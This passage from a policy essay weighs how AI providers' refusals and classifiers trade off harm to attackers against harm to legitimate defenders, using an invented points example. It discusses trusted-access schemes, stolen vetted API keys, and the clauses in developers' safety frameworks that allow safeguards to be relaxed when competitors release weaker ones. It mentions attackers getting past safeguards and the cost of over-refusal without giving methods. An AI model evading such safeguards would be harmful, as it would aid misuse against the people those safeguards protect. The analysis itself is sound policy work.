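In the earlier invented example, the hosted model gives 80 points of help and the open-weight model gives 60. An attacker who gets past the hosted model's safeguard one time in five, and otherwise uses the open-weight model, loses 16 points on average. A defender who accepts the refusal and switches to the open-weight model loses 20. The safeguard hurts an honest defender slightly more than it hurts a persistent attacker, so it is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs the legitimate work it disrupts. That is plausible for building exploits against secure networks, but much less so for reading logs.

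Refusals also hinder evaluators. SaferAI did not finish its cyber test of Claude Opus 4.7, so outsiders have a less complete comparison between hosted and open-weight models. The British and American government institutes avoid this by testing hosted models with their filters off, but small nonprofits may not get the same access.

### Trusted access and its limits

The providers' main response is trusted access. In the example, a vetted defender would get all 80 points while the attacker still faced the safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using those of their models that are best at hacking, and Anthropic's policy exempts trusted users from some of its biology and chemistry classifiers.

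Enrolling takes time that an organization under attack doesn't have. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme only after the breach. Defenders therefore have to apply before an attack, which large security teams are likely to do but small hospitals or volunteer programmers often won't. Defenders may also be reluctant to send stolen passwords and customer data to another company during an incident.

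Vetted accounts are also worth stealing. Criminals already use stolen Claude keys to attack other organizations, and one tried to reach an unreleased Claude model with a stolen key. Providers can watch trusted accounts more closely, but much of what a thief would do with one looks like ordinary security work.

Vetting is even harder in biology, where the danger may come from a qualified scientist. The researchers in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, so checking their employers and qualifications might not have excluded them. A provider would also have to assess what each person was working on.

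Some schemes don't give people the model. Zhipu lets maintainers of open-source projects have their code scanned for bugs by a GLM model. A hosted provider could do the same with its strongest model and send maintainers only the results, which would require much less vetting than giving them access. The scans would help find flaws but not respond to an attack, and somebody would still have to install the fixes. OpenAI's blueprint lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades, and trusted access to a model solves none of them by itself.

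### What the developers' rules say about weaker competitors

Once an open-weight model can do what a hosted one can, its provider may want to relax its safeguards. OpenAI has allowed for this since April 2025. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It sets four conditions:

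- OpenAI would "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

When OpenAI wrote this clause, its *Preparedness Framework* stated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had rated a model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* says that this rating requires stronger safeguards. That assessment still linked to the 2025 framework, but the clause may change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that the company was rewriting the framework.

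GLM-5.3 is arguably the kind of release the clause describes. But relaxing Astra's safeguards would add to the risk until an open-weight model matched Astra, and none had come close on AISI's hardest network. OpenAI would have a better case for relaxing refusals only on tasks that open-weight models already do well. Relaxing those would help defenders and give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and some people who misuse models might return to a service that can monitor them.

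In older versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It promises to stay in line with the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

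Anthropic is supposed to follow its own plans whatever competitors do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, monitoring for new jailbreaks and security controls. A competitor's open-weight release would therefore not by itself free Anthropic from that commitment. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has revised it eight times since 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February 2026 revision, an Anthropic employee points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

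The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a related condition, under which Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. A company that did so could end the lead sooner than any open-weight developer would. Suppose a hosted competitor whose model gives 75 points of help dropped its safeguards because a 60-point open-weight model had none. The best alternative to the 80-point model would immediately rise from 60 to 75 points, and the 80-point model's safeguards would then remove 4 points of help instead of 16.
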